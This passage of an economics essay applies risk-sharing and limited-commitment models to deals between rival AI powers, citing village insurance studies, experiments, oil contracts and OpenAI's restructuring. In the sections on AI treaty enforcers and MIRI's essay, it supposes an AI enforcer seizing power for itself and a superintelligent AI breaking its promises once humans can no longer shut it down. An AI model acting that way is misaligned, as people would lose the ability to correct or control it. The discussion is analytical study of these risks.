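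*OpenAI confidentially files paperwork for IPO* (Grinstein, 2026) reported that the company had filed in June 2026 to sell shares to the public. By then, Elon Musk had lost a lawsuit that accused Altman of abandoning the company's original mission. In September the Foundation appointed a second director who does not sit on the company's board, about six weeks before the deadline in its agreement with California. The other nine directors sit on both boards, according to *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a critical review of the agreement's first year.

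At the end of 2025, the OpenAI Foundation held shares and rights to shares worth about $167 billion, and it had made about $41 million in grants that year, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). Bracy (2026) points out in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* that the Foundation could sell its 26% stake and still control the company's board through a special class of shares. It would then keep its say over safety but lose its claim on a future windfall.

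OpenAI renegotiated its promise with its investors, its nonprofit's board and two state officials, so it did not break the promise in the sense of the earlier models. The public was supposed to benefit from profits above the caps, but it had no direct say. Delaware's attorney general legally represents the nonprofit's beneficiaries, in this case all of humanity, and chose not to object. A legal promise lasts only as long as those who can waive it are unwilling to do so. A deal between two rivals would be safer in this respect, because the side owed the money would have to agree to give it up, but this protection lasts only while the weaker side can safely refuse.

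### AI systems that could enforce a treaty

No court can hold the United States or China to such a deal, but AI systems might. Forethought suggests that each government could hand some decisions to an AI system designed to carry out the deal even against that government's wishes. The system might retaliate automatically if the other side cheated. The Soviet "Dead Hand", built to launch a nuclear counterattack even if the country's leaders were dead, worked on a similar principle. Unlike Dead Hand, an AI system could respond to a small breach with a small punishment. Each government could also design its system to damage its own side if that government defaulted.

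Forethought also considers a joint enforcer, an impartial military controlled by AI systems that both powers helped design. Nobody has built a world police force strong enough to restrain great powers, partly because whoever captured it would gain enormous power. Rivals can bribe or threaten human commanders, who may also favor their own country. Forethought hopes that an AI commander could be tamper-proof and that both sides could check its motives before arming it.

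A strong enforcer can make a leader comply without succeeding every time. The formula for sabotage also applies here. Suppose a leader with a permanent lead and logarithmic utility must give half its output to a laggard that produces nothing. The table shows the minimum chance of success the enforcer needs for the leader to comply.

| Share of the leader's output the enforcer can permanently destroy | Chance of success needed to sustain an even split |
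|---|---|
| 50% | 100% |
| 60% | 76% |
| 90% | 30% |
| 99% | 15% |

However, an enforcer that can destroy more also does more damage when it makes a mistake. Suppose that each year it has a 1% chance of wrongly punishing a leader that has kept the deal. With β at 0.95, the leader would give up as much as 14% of its output forever to remove this risk if the enforcer destroys 60% of its output, and as much as 52% if the enforcer destroys 99%. Small punishments for small breaches would make errors less harmful, but they would do less to deter a leader that planned to seize everything at once.

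### Who can trust the enforcer?

Forethought points out that AI enforcement brings back the problem of checking on a rival. A government might announce that its AI system will punish it for cheating, but the other side would have to verify that the system would do so. Because the two sides must sign early, they would also rely on mechanisms that nobody has tested under pressure. Forethought is more hopeful than not that some combination of mechanisms could work, although it worries that leaders may find the most promising ones too strange to accept.

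*AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, an online essay by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), is far more pessimistic. It considers an AI that humans can still shut down and that offers to share the universe's resources with them if they let it become superintelligent. The researchers argue that the AI would have no reason to keep its promise once humans could no longer punish it. People often keep promises even when they would gain by breaking them, but the researchers see this as a quirk of human evolution that an AI is unlikely to share.

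Even an AI that sincerely committed itself would have trouble proving it. The essay compares humans to someone buying a used car for $8,000. The car is worth $10,000 if it runs and nothing if it doesn't, so the buyer should be at least 80% sure that it runs. A dealer who notices that the buyer can't tell the difference will offer broken cars. Governments that commissioned an AI enforcer would be in the buyer's position if they couldn't predict how it would behave in power. The researchers accept that weaker AI systems may keep their word, but they doubt that such a system's promises would bind a much smarter successor. Governments would therefore have to decide again whether to trust an enforcer each time it was upgraded.

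In the bargaining model of Mohseni (2026), *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, an AI that neither needs humans nor cares about them will leave them better off than before AI only if they can inflict large enough losses on it. For example, if AI makes resources ten times as productive for humans, they need 10% of all resources to be as well off as before. To secure more than that, they must be able to make the AI lose more than 10% of its output. The same rule linked the share a leader would honor to the penalty for default. An AI enforcer strong enough to restrain a superpower would be very hard for anyone to punish, so its makers would have to rely on its goals.

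Deals between AI systems look more promising. The MIRI researchers describe a simple program called FairBot, which cooperates with another program if and only if it can prove that the other will cooperate with it. They proved that two FairBots cooperate even if their code is different. Superintelligent systems that could inspect each other's internal workings might make binding commitments in a similar way, or they might jointly supervise the construction of a third system and hand it power in small steps. The AI systems of two rival governments might therefore be able to strike a binding deal, but neither government could be sure that its own system still represented it.

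Forethought's example illustrates how much governments would need to trust an enforcer. In it, the two powers can either race at even odds or set up a joint enforcer. If the enforcer works, each gets 5,000 units. If it fails, perhaps by seizing power for itself, each is left with 1. With logarithmic utility, both would prefer the enforcer if it had at least a 54% chance of working. With square-root utility, they would require 71%, and with linear utility they would rather race even if the enforcer were certain to work.

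The 54% figure is so low because each power already has an even chance of ruin if it races. The rest of the world might want much better odds, because a race would probably leave at least one human government in charge, while an enforcer that seized power might leave none.

### Why a guaranteed minimum can backfire

Outside enforcement can also reduce the amount that parties share voluntarily. A penalty deters parties from leaving an agreement, but a guaranteed minimum income makes leaving more attractive. In the earlier coin toss, a small guarantee taken out of the pie more than halved what the loser consumed. Similar problems can arise even when an outsider pays for the guarantee.

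Attanasio and Ríos-Rull's result about public insurance, mentioned earlier, concerns risks that strike a whole village at once, such as floods. Without aid, a household that has stopped helping its neighbors faces disaster if its own crop also fails in a flood year. If the government guarantees aid after floods, households have less to fear from such a break with their neighbors, so they have less reason to help them in ordinary years. Krueger and Perri (2010), in *Public versus Private Risk Sharing*, also study the relationship between public and private insurance.

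An international fund for countries that fall behind in AI could have the same effect. In the earlier coin toss with square-root utility and β at 0.5, suppose an outside fund pays the loser of each toss, whether or not the two parties still have a deal. This money is added on top of the pie, and neither party contributes to it.

| Fund's payment to the loser | Most the winner will add | What the loser consumes | Each party's expected utility per period |
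|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36% | 36% | 0.70 |
| 1% | 26% | 27% | 0.69 |
| 5% | 13% | 18% | 0.68 |
| 10% | 2% | 12% | 0.67 |
| 16% | 0 | 16% | 0.70 |
| 25% | 0 | 25% | 0.75 |

If the fund paid less than 16% of the pie, both parties would be better off without it, judged before each toss. The fund's payment makes exclusion so much less painful that the winner cuts its own payment by more than the fund provides.

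The result changes if the fund refuses to help anyone who has defaulted. A payment of 5% then raises the loser's consumption from 36% to about 45%, and each party's expected utility from 0.70 to 0.72, because a defaulter now loses the fund's help as well as its rival's. But the fund would have to let a ruined country suffer because it had once broken a deal. If the winner expected the fund to help anyway, the condition would not deter default.

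A guarantee also does less harm when the lead is likely to last, because there is less voluntary sharing for it to displace. The next table uses the earlier model of a persistent lead, with square-root utility, β = 0.95, and a laggard that produces nothing.

| Reversal chance per year | Laggard's share without a guarantee | Guarantee at which the leader stops sharing |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 26% | 7.6% |
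| 1% | 10% | 2.5% |
| 0.5% | 3% | 0.8% |
| 0 | 0 | the leader shares nothing anyway |

An unconditional guarantee makes the laggard better off only if it exceeds the share in the middle column. If the chance of a reversal is 1%, for example, a 5% guarantee would leave the laggard with half of what the leader would have given it voluntarily. If the chance is 0.5%, the same guarantee would give the laggard more than the leader would.

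If the lead can never be reversed, the leader does not expect to need help itself, so a guarantee displaces no voluntary insurance and does not reduce any share the leader gives to avoid a direct penalty. Even a small guarantee could then be very valuable. In Forethought's example, guaranteeing the loser 100 units would raise each side's expected utility before the race from 2 to 3, about 59% of the gain from an even split. The guarantee is difficult to fund because, after a decisive victory, the winner may be the only one rich enough to do so, and it would have to keep that promise too.

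## How well the models predict real behavior

The shares calculated so far depend on the assumption that people keep a promise when doing so benefits them and break it when it doesn't. Economists have tested this assumption using farm households' records, experiments, and governments' dealings with oil companies. None of these cases closely matches that of a power that has just won a race to advanced AI.

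### Three villages in southern India

Ligon and colleagues tested their model on records that a crop research institute collected in three villages. They used six years of data from the late 1970s and early 1980s, covering 34 households in Aurepalle, 36 in Shirapur and 36 in Kanzara. They measured consumption as food and clothing, adjusted for the size and makeup of each household.

They calculated what each household would have consumed under four arrangements: living entirely on its own income, full insurance, the best stationary contract, and the best contract with memory. For the contract with memory, they started from each household's first-year consumption and applied the updating rule using its actual income in each later year. Solving the model for a whole village at once was impractical, so they treated the rest of the village as each household's single partner.

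Full insurance fitted the records far better than no insurance, and both self-enforcing contracts fitted better still. Full insurance also fitted only with implausible values of relative risk aversion, γ: about 27 in Aurepalle and 0.01 in Kanzara. With self-enforcing contracts, the estimates of γ were between 1.4 and 1.6 in all three villages.

Memory improved the fit less than the earlier example suggests. In Aurepalle, the correlation between predicted and actual consumption was 0.731 for the stationary contract and 0.734 for the best contract. The gain was a little larger in the other two villages.

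The stationary version of the model cannot separate fear of a penalty from hope of future help, because both affect a household's payments in the same way. Ligon and colleagues therefore set the discount factor to zero and let the penalty stand for both. Households that ignored the future but faced a penalty of 11% to 14% of their consumption would have behaved much as the real ones did. The distinction matters for an AI leader, because a runaway lead removes the hope of future help but may leave some penalties in place.

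### Why one set of estimates cannot fit everything

Ligon and colleagues estimated the contract with memory in two ways. In the levels version, they chose the parameters that best predict how much each household consumed. In the changes version, they chose those that best predict how each household's share of village consumption moved from year to year. Both sets of results imply that people share, but they differ on almost everything else.

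| | Aurepalle | Shirapur | Kanzara |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual change in consumption share, as a percentage of the change in income share | 28% | 12% | 13% |
| Changes version's prediction | 12.5% | 12.5% | 13% |
| Levels version's prediction | 0.03% | 0.03% | 0.03% |
| Penalty for default in the changes version | almost none | almost none | almost none |
| Penalty for default in the levels version, as a share of consumption in every period | 11.8% | 15.9% | 21.1% |

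Ligon and colleagues describe the changes version as very much in line with the data. That is true of Shirapur and Kanzara, but in Aurepalle it predicts less than half of the actual response. It did better in a separate check, where they regressed its prediction errors on household income and found almost no relationship in the three villages combined. The levels version's errors were clearly related to income.

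The changes version does worse at predicting who consumes how much. It has almost no penalty for leaving the arrangement, so only the prospect of future help keeps a household in it. After a good harvest, a household would often leave unless its neighbors let it keep more, which produces roughly the observed link between income and consumption. But a household with a high average income would also do well alone, so its neighbors have to let it keep more in most years. This makes the predicted consumption gap between rich and poor households wider than the real one.

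A large penalty narrows that gap, because a well-off household will then accept a smaller share rather than leave. But households will also rarely want to leave after a good harvest, so their consumption barely responds to income. No single penalty can match both the modest inequality in these villages and the way consumption followed the harvests.

This failure matters more for AI than the successes do, because a household that is richer than its neighbors year after year is the closest thing in the records to a leader with a lasting lead. The insurance motive alone predicts that such a household will keep most of its advantage, but the real households consumed less than predicted. If the levels version is right about the penalties, the earlier rule for permanent penalties implies that a permanently lucky household would share as much as 12% to 21% of its consumption, whereas it would share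 almost nothing if the changes version is right.

However, the richer households may not have given the difference away. Recorded income was about twice recorded consumption in Aurepalle and Kanzara, and Ligon and colleagues removed this gap by scaling down everyone's income by the same proportion. If richer households saved a larger fraction of their income, the model would overstate their consumption even if they shared nothing extra. Ligon and colleagues also suggest that people may become more averse to proportional risks as they grow richer, or that large households, which tend to be wealthier, can live more cheaply per person.

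### Households that hide their luck

A limited-commitment model can fit data on partial insurance well even when limited commitment isn't the cause, because other obstacles also make insurance partial. Neighbors may not be able to see how hard an insured household works, a problem called moral hazard, or how much it has earned. In *Distinguishing barriers to insurance in Thai villages*, Kinnan (2011) looked for a way to tell these explanations apart by their predictions, using seven years of monthly interviews with 531 households in 16 villages.

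If limited commitment is the obstacle, last year's consumption already reflects everything about a household's past that affects its share. Once we know that and how the village as a whole is doing, last year's income should not help predict this year's consumption. Kinnan shows that the same is true under moral hazard, but not when households can hide their income. In that case neighbors need to discourage households from feigning a bad year, and the most efficient way is to help anyone who reports one now but treat them worse later. A household that badly needs help today will accept these terms, but they appeal less to one that is secretly doing well. Low income last year should then predict lower consumption this year than last year's consumption alone would suggest.

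Kinnan found that among households that consumed the same amount last year, those whose income had been 10% higher consumed about 0.4% more this year. The effect is small, but Kinnan still found it after correcting for errors in measured consumption and without assuming any shape for the utility function.

The Thai data also contradict the amnesia property. Households whose consumption grew fastest should be the ones their neighbors had to keep from leaving, so their past consumption should not help predict their current consumption. Instead, it predicted current consumption better for these households than for others. This evidence is weaker because recording errors can make a household's consumption appear to jump, and sorting households by measured growth then creates a link with past consumption even if the theory is right. The published version, Kinnan (2022), still rejects both limited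 commitment and moral hazard.

Other studies reach different conclusions. Dubois, Jullien and Magnac (2008), in *Formal and Informal Risk Sharing in LDCs*, find that the temptation to leave does limit informal insurance in Pakistani villages, and that households use formal contracts to make this less frequent. Results can differ even within one dataset. Kinnan notes that when Ligon tested for moral hazard in the Indian data in 1998, it best explained consumption in two of three villages. Karaivanov, Mojon and colleagues (2026), in *Digital Safety Nets*, identify the best-fitting obstacle separately for each group of Thai households or Spanish firms they study.

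Karaivanov shows in *Dynamic Risk Sharing with Escrow* (2026) that deposits ease limited commitment but not hidden income, so AI rivals need to know which obstacle they face. Rivals who are nearly level could face both. After a decisive win, a leader whose economy had become a hundred times larger than its rival's could hardly pretend to be poor, so the main problem would be that it could refuse to share.

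### When leaving becomes easier

The models predict that people will insure each other less if they can do better alone. Temporary work in a city gives villagers that option. *Temporary Migration and Endogenous Risk-Sharing in Village India* (Morten 2017) studies its effect using newer records from the same Indian survey, from 2001 to 2004. About a fifth of households sent someone away to work each year, typically for six months.

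Morten fitted a limited-commitment model in which households also decide whether to migrate, then simulated the same villages without migration. The correlation between income and consumption was 6.4% without migration and 19.8% with it. The correlation rose about as much among households that did not migrate, even though their incomes were the same in both cases. These households lost some insurance because households that could leave were less willing to share.

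These results are simulated, so they show what the theory implies for realistic villages and do not test it independently. In the raw data, insurance was worse in villages where more people migrated. That is consistent with the theory, but poor insurance may also have led people to migrate.

Morten also simulated an Indian program that guarantees rural households 100 days of paid work a year. In a village without migration, the guarantee crowded out so much informal sharing that households were worse off by the equivalent of 1.6% of consumption. Guaranteed minimums had the same effect in the coin toss. But households gained when Morten assumed a γ above about 1.6, or allowed for migration, which the program made less necessary. The published version, Morten (2019), again finds that the program reduces both migration and sharing.

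An experiment in Bangladesh produced the opposite result. In 2008, researchers offered poor households in 68 villages the price of a return bus ticket, about $8.50, if a member went away to work during the hungry season before the harvest. Households in 32 other villages received no offer. The offer raised migration by 22 percentage points that year. In *Migration and Informal Insurance*, Meghir, Mobarak and colleagues (2019) used a 2011 survey to see how sharing had changed.

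Risk-sharing was better in villages that received the offer. In villages without it, a household with 10% more income than its neighbors consumed about 1.6% more, compared with about 0.8% more in villages with it. In villages with the offer, people who gave money to others in the community gave 65% more than givers elsewhere, and savings did not noticeably change. Households there that had sent nobody away were also better insured. When Meghir and colleagues compared each household with itself before the experiment, the estimated effect was about as large but was not statistically significant until they added a third round of data.

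One model can explain both countries' results. Looking for work in a distant city is a gamble, and a family close to hunger may not dare to take it without neighbors to fall back on. If the gamble is risky enough, cheaper travel makes the neighbors more valuable, and the migrants' earnings leave more to share. If city work is fairly safe, a family that can get it needs its neighbors less. The effect also depends on how long the opportunity lasts. The bus ticket was offered only once, so it did little to improve a household's prospects if it stopped sharing for good. In the simulations, a permanent subsidy makes sharing worse.

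A lasting AI lead would resemble the permanent subsidy, because it would improve how well the leader could do alone every year. Something like the Bangladeshi result could occur earlier, if both sides wanted to try an expensive approach to AI that might fail and neither could absorb the loss alone. The promise of help would make the attempt possible, so a side that broke the agreement would have to give up such attempts.

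Fitted models also give low estimates of patience. Morten estimates a discount factor of 0.75 a year, mainly because consumption followed income quite closely, and the model can match that only if households care little about future insurance. If the households were hiding income, as Kinnan concludes Thai villagers do, patient people would look impatient in the same records. Patience matters when one party has a lasting lead. In the earlier example with logarithmic utility, a 2% yearly chance of reversal and a laggard who can produce 5% of joint output alone, the laggard consumes 49% of joint output when the discount factor is 0.95. At Morten's 0.75, it would consume slightly less than 6%, nearly all of which it could produce alone.

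### Sharing in experiments

Experiments avoid some of these problems because the researcher sets the incomes and the rules. Charness and Genicot put participants in pairs and gave each person a fixed amount in every period. One of the two, chosen at random, received extra. Either could then transfer money to the other, but neither had to. After each period the pair had a fixed chance of separating, which plays the same role as the discount factor in the models.

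Charness and Genicot found that participants insured each other, and that they transferred more when the pair was more likely to stay together. People who were more averse to risk also transferred more. Both results support the theory. Unexpectedly, transfers were smaller when the two started with unequal fixed amounts, which the researchers suspect had to do with how people saw themselves in relation to their partner. If governments behaved similarly, rivals of unequal size would share less than their incentives allow.

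Chandrasekhar, Kinnan and Larreguy (2011) ran games with villagers in rural India for *Information, Networks and Informal Insurance*. Each game had a one-in-six chance of ending after each round, equivalent to a discount factor of about 0.83. The researchers varied whether partners could break their promises and whether they could hide their income. Kinnan reports that letting people misreport their income had a sizable effect, so hidden income can undermine sharing even in a controlled experiment.

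Barr (2003), in *Risk Pooling, Commitment, and Information*, compared different kinds of enforcement among 678 people in 23 Zimbabwean villages. Each person chose one of six gambles, ranging from a guaranteed 100 Zimbabwean dollars to an even chance of 400 or nothing, at a time when a day's casual work paid about 200. The next day they chose again, and in 20 of the villages they could first form groups whose members would split their winnings equally. The rules for leaving a group differed from village to village.

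| Rule for leaving a group | Stayed out of groups | Winners who left their group |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody could leave | 31% | not possible |
| Members could leave in secret after seeing their own result | 59% | 7 of 32 |
| Members could leave, but only by raising a hand in front of everyone | 68% | 1 of 34 |

A winner who cared only about that day's money would usually have left, especially when leaving was secret, but 78% of winners stayed even then. They may have expected to need their neighbors again, or wanted to keep their word. Winners were more loyal than a model of purely selfish players predicts, although the stakes were small, at most two days' pay.

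Weak enforcement did more harm before the gambles than after them. When members could leave, more than half of the villagers never joined a group, and those who did took no more risk than people playing alone. In groups that nobody could leave, members chose riskier gambles with higher average winnings. Two governments considering an early deal might likewise refuse to sign because each fears the other would not pay, even if the winner would have paid.

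Making departures public almost eliminated them but did not encourage people to join. No group in the villages with public exit had more than five members, while groups with secret exit had as many as ten. Barr suggests that people may have feared giving in to temptation and being shamed for it, or may have wanted to avoid a quarrel with a neighbor who left. Strict verification of an AI deal could deter cheating but also make some leaders less willing to sign.

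Barr also compared the groups with records of who helped whom outside the game. The two overlapped more than chance would explain in four out of five villages, though only by a lenient statistical standard and with two chances to find a match in each village. People's choices about whom to trust in the game were probably related to whom they already trusted.

### Kin, neighbors and luck that turns

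Villagers often share with relatives and friends, and some may do so out of affection. Ligon and colleagues describe two studies with different findings on the role of altruism. Foster and Rosenzweig found that limited commitment considerably restricted transfers in India and Pakistan, and that altruism between relatives helped overcome this. Lund and Fafchamps found that Filipino rice farmers shared within networks of family and friends, but saw little sign of altruism.

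Even mild altruism can sustain sharing when one household has a permanent lead and so has no need for insurance. Suppose the leading household has logarithmic utility and gives its neighbor's utility a weight θ relative to its own. It will choose to raise the neighbor's consumption to a fraction θ/(1 + θ) of their joint output if the neighbor would otherwise have less than that. With θ at 0.1, that fraction is 9%, even with no chance of a reversal and no penalty for refusing to share. If altruism explains some of the sharing in villages, estimates based on villages overstate how much a selfish leader would share. Rival governments might even have a negative θ, because each sees the other's gains as a threat.

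Luck also reverses much faster in a village than it would in the AI race. Morten found that, apart from lasting differences between households, a household's income one year barely predicted its income the next. Ligon and colleagues assumed the same when they fitted their model. The reversal chance, *q*, is therefore close to one-half, as in the coin toss. So these tests support the models when *q* is large, but provide almost no evidence about the steep fall in the honored share when *q* drops to 1% or 2% a year. Kinnan cites a study that found American households were partly insured even against lasting changes in income, but Americans also have taxes, public benefits and courts.

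The number of parties matters less than it may seem. Bold and Broer point out that the standard village model wrongly predicts that consumption will respond more to a rise in income than to a fall. In a large village, neighbors have to let a lucky household keep more, but there are so many of them that each one's consumption falls only slightly. Bold and Broer modeled small groups partly to address this problem. It would not arise with two AI powers, because any share one side gained would be lost by the other.

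### When a government's windfall is oil

Oil contracts resemble an AI deal more closely in one respect, because often no court can make a government pay when it breaks its promise to a foreign company. In *Determinants of Nationalization in the Oil Sector*, Guriev, Kolotilin and Sonin (2011) studied governments' seizures of oil companies' assets around the world between 1960 and 2006, and found that seizures were more likely when oil prices were high and when political institutions were weak.

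A temporarily high oil price can lead a government to break its contract with an oil company. Suppose the company runs an oil field and keeps 20% of the revenue. If the government seized the field, it would keep all the revenue this year, but its own engineers would produce 24% less from next year on. Assume the government does not mind risk and has a discount factor of 0.9. At a normal price of 1, seizing the field would gain it 0.20 now and lose it 0.04 in every later year, a loss worth 0.36 today, so it keeps the contract. If the price tripled for one year, the gain would be 0.60 and the later loss would still be 0.36, so the government would seize the field, as it would at any price above 1.8 that year.

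The spike has this effect because it is temporary. If the price tripled forever, the later losses from default would triple too, and the government would again keep the contract. A lasting AI windfall would be like the permanent price rise if the losses from default grew in proportion to the windfall, and like the spike if they stayed at their earlier level.

Stroebel and van Benthem (2013), in *Resource Extraction Contracts under Threat of Expropriation*, examine the terms of oil contracts. An oil company can insure a government against price swings by paying it a fairly steady amount and keeping most of the gain when the price is high. The government is then most tempted to take over when the price is high. They found that contracts offered more of this insurance to countries for which a seizure would be costly, and less to countries with the expertise to produce oil themselves, so companies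 evidently foresaw the temptation. An AI leader that no longer needed its rival's chips, engineers or markets would be like a country that can produce oil itself.

The example also suggests that a promise can last longer if the party tempted to break it keeps more when the temptation is greatest. If the contract had cut the company's share to 12% in the year the price tripled, the government would have had no reason to seize the field, and the company would still have earned 0.36, more than its usual 0.20. The Windfall Clause's rates instead rise with profits. That may be fairer, but a firm would owe the largest share just when it has the most to gain from refusing to pay.
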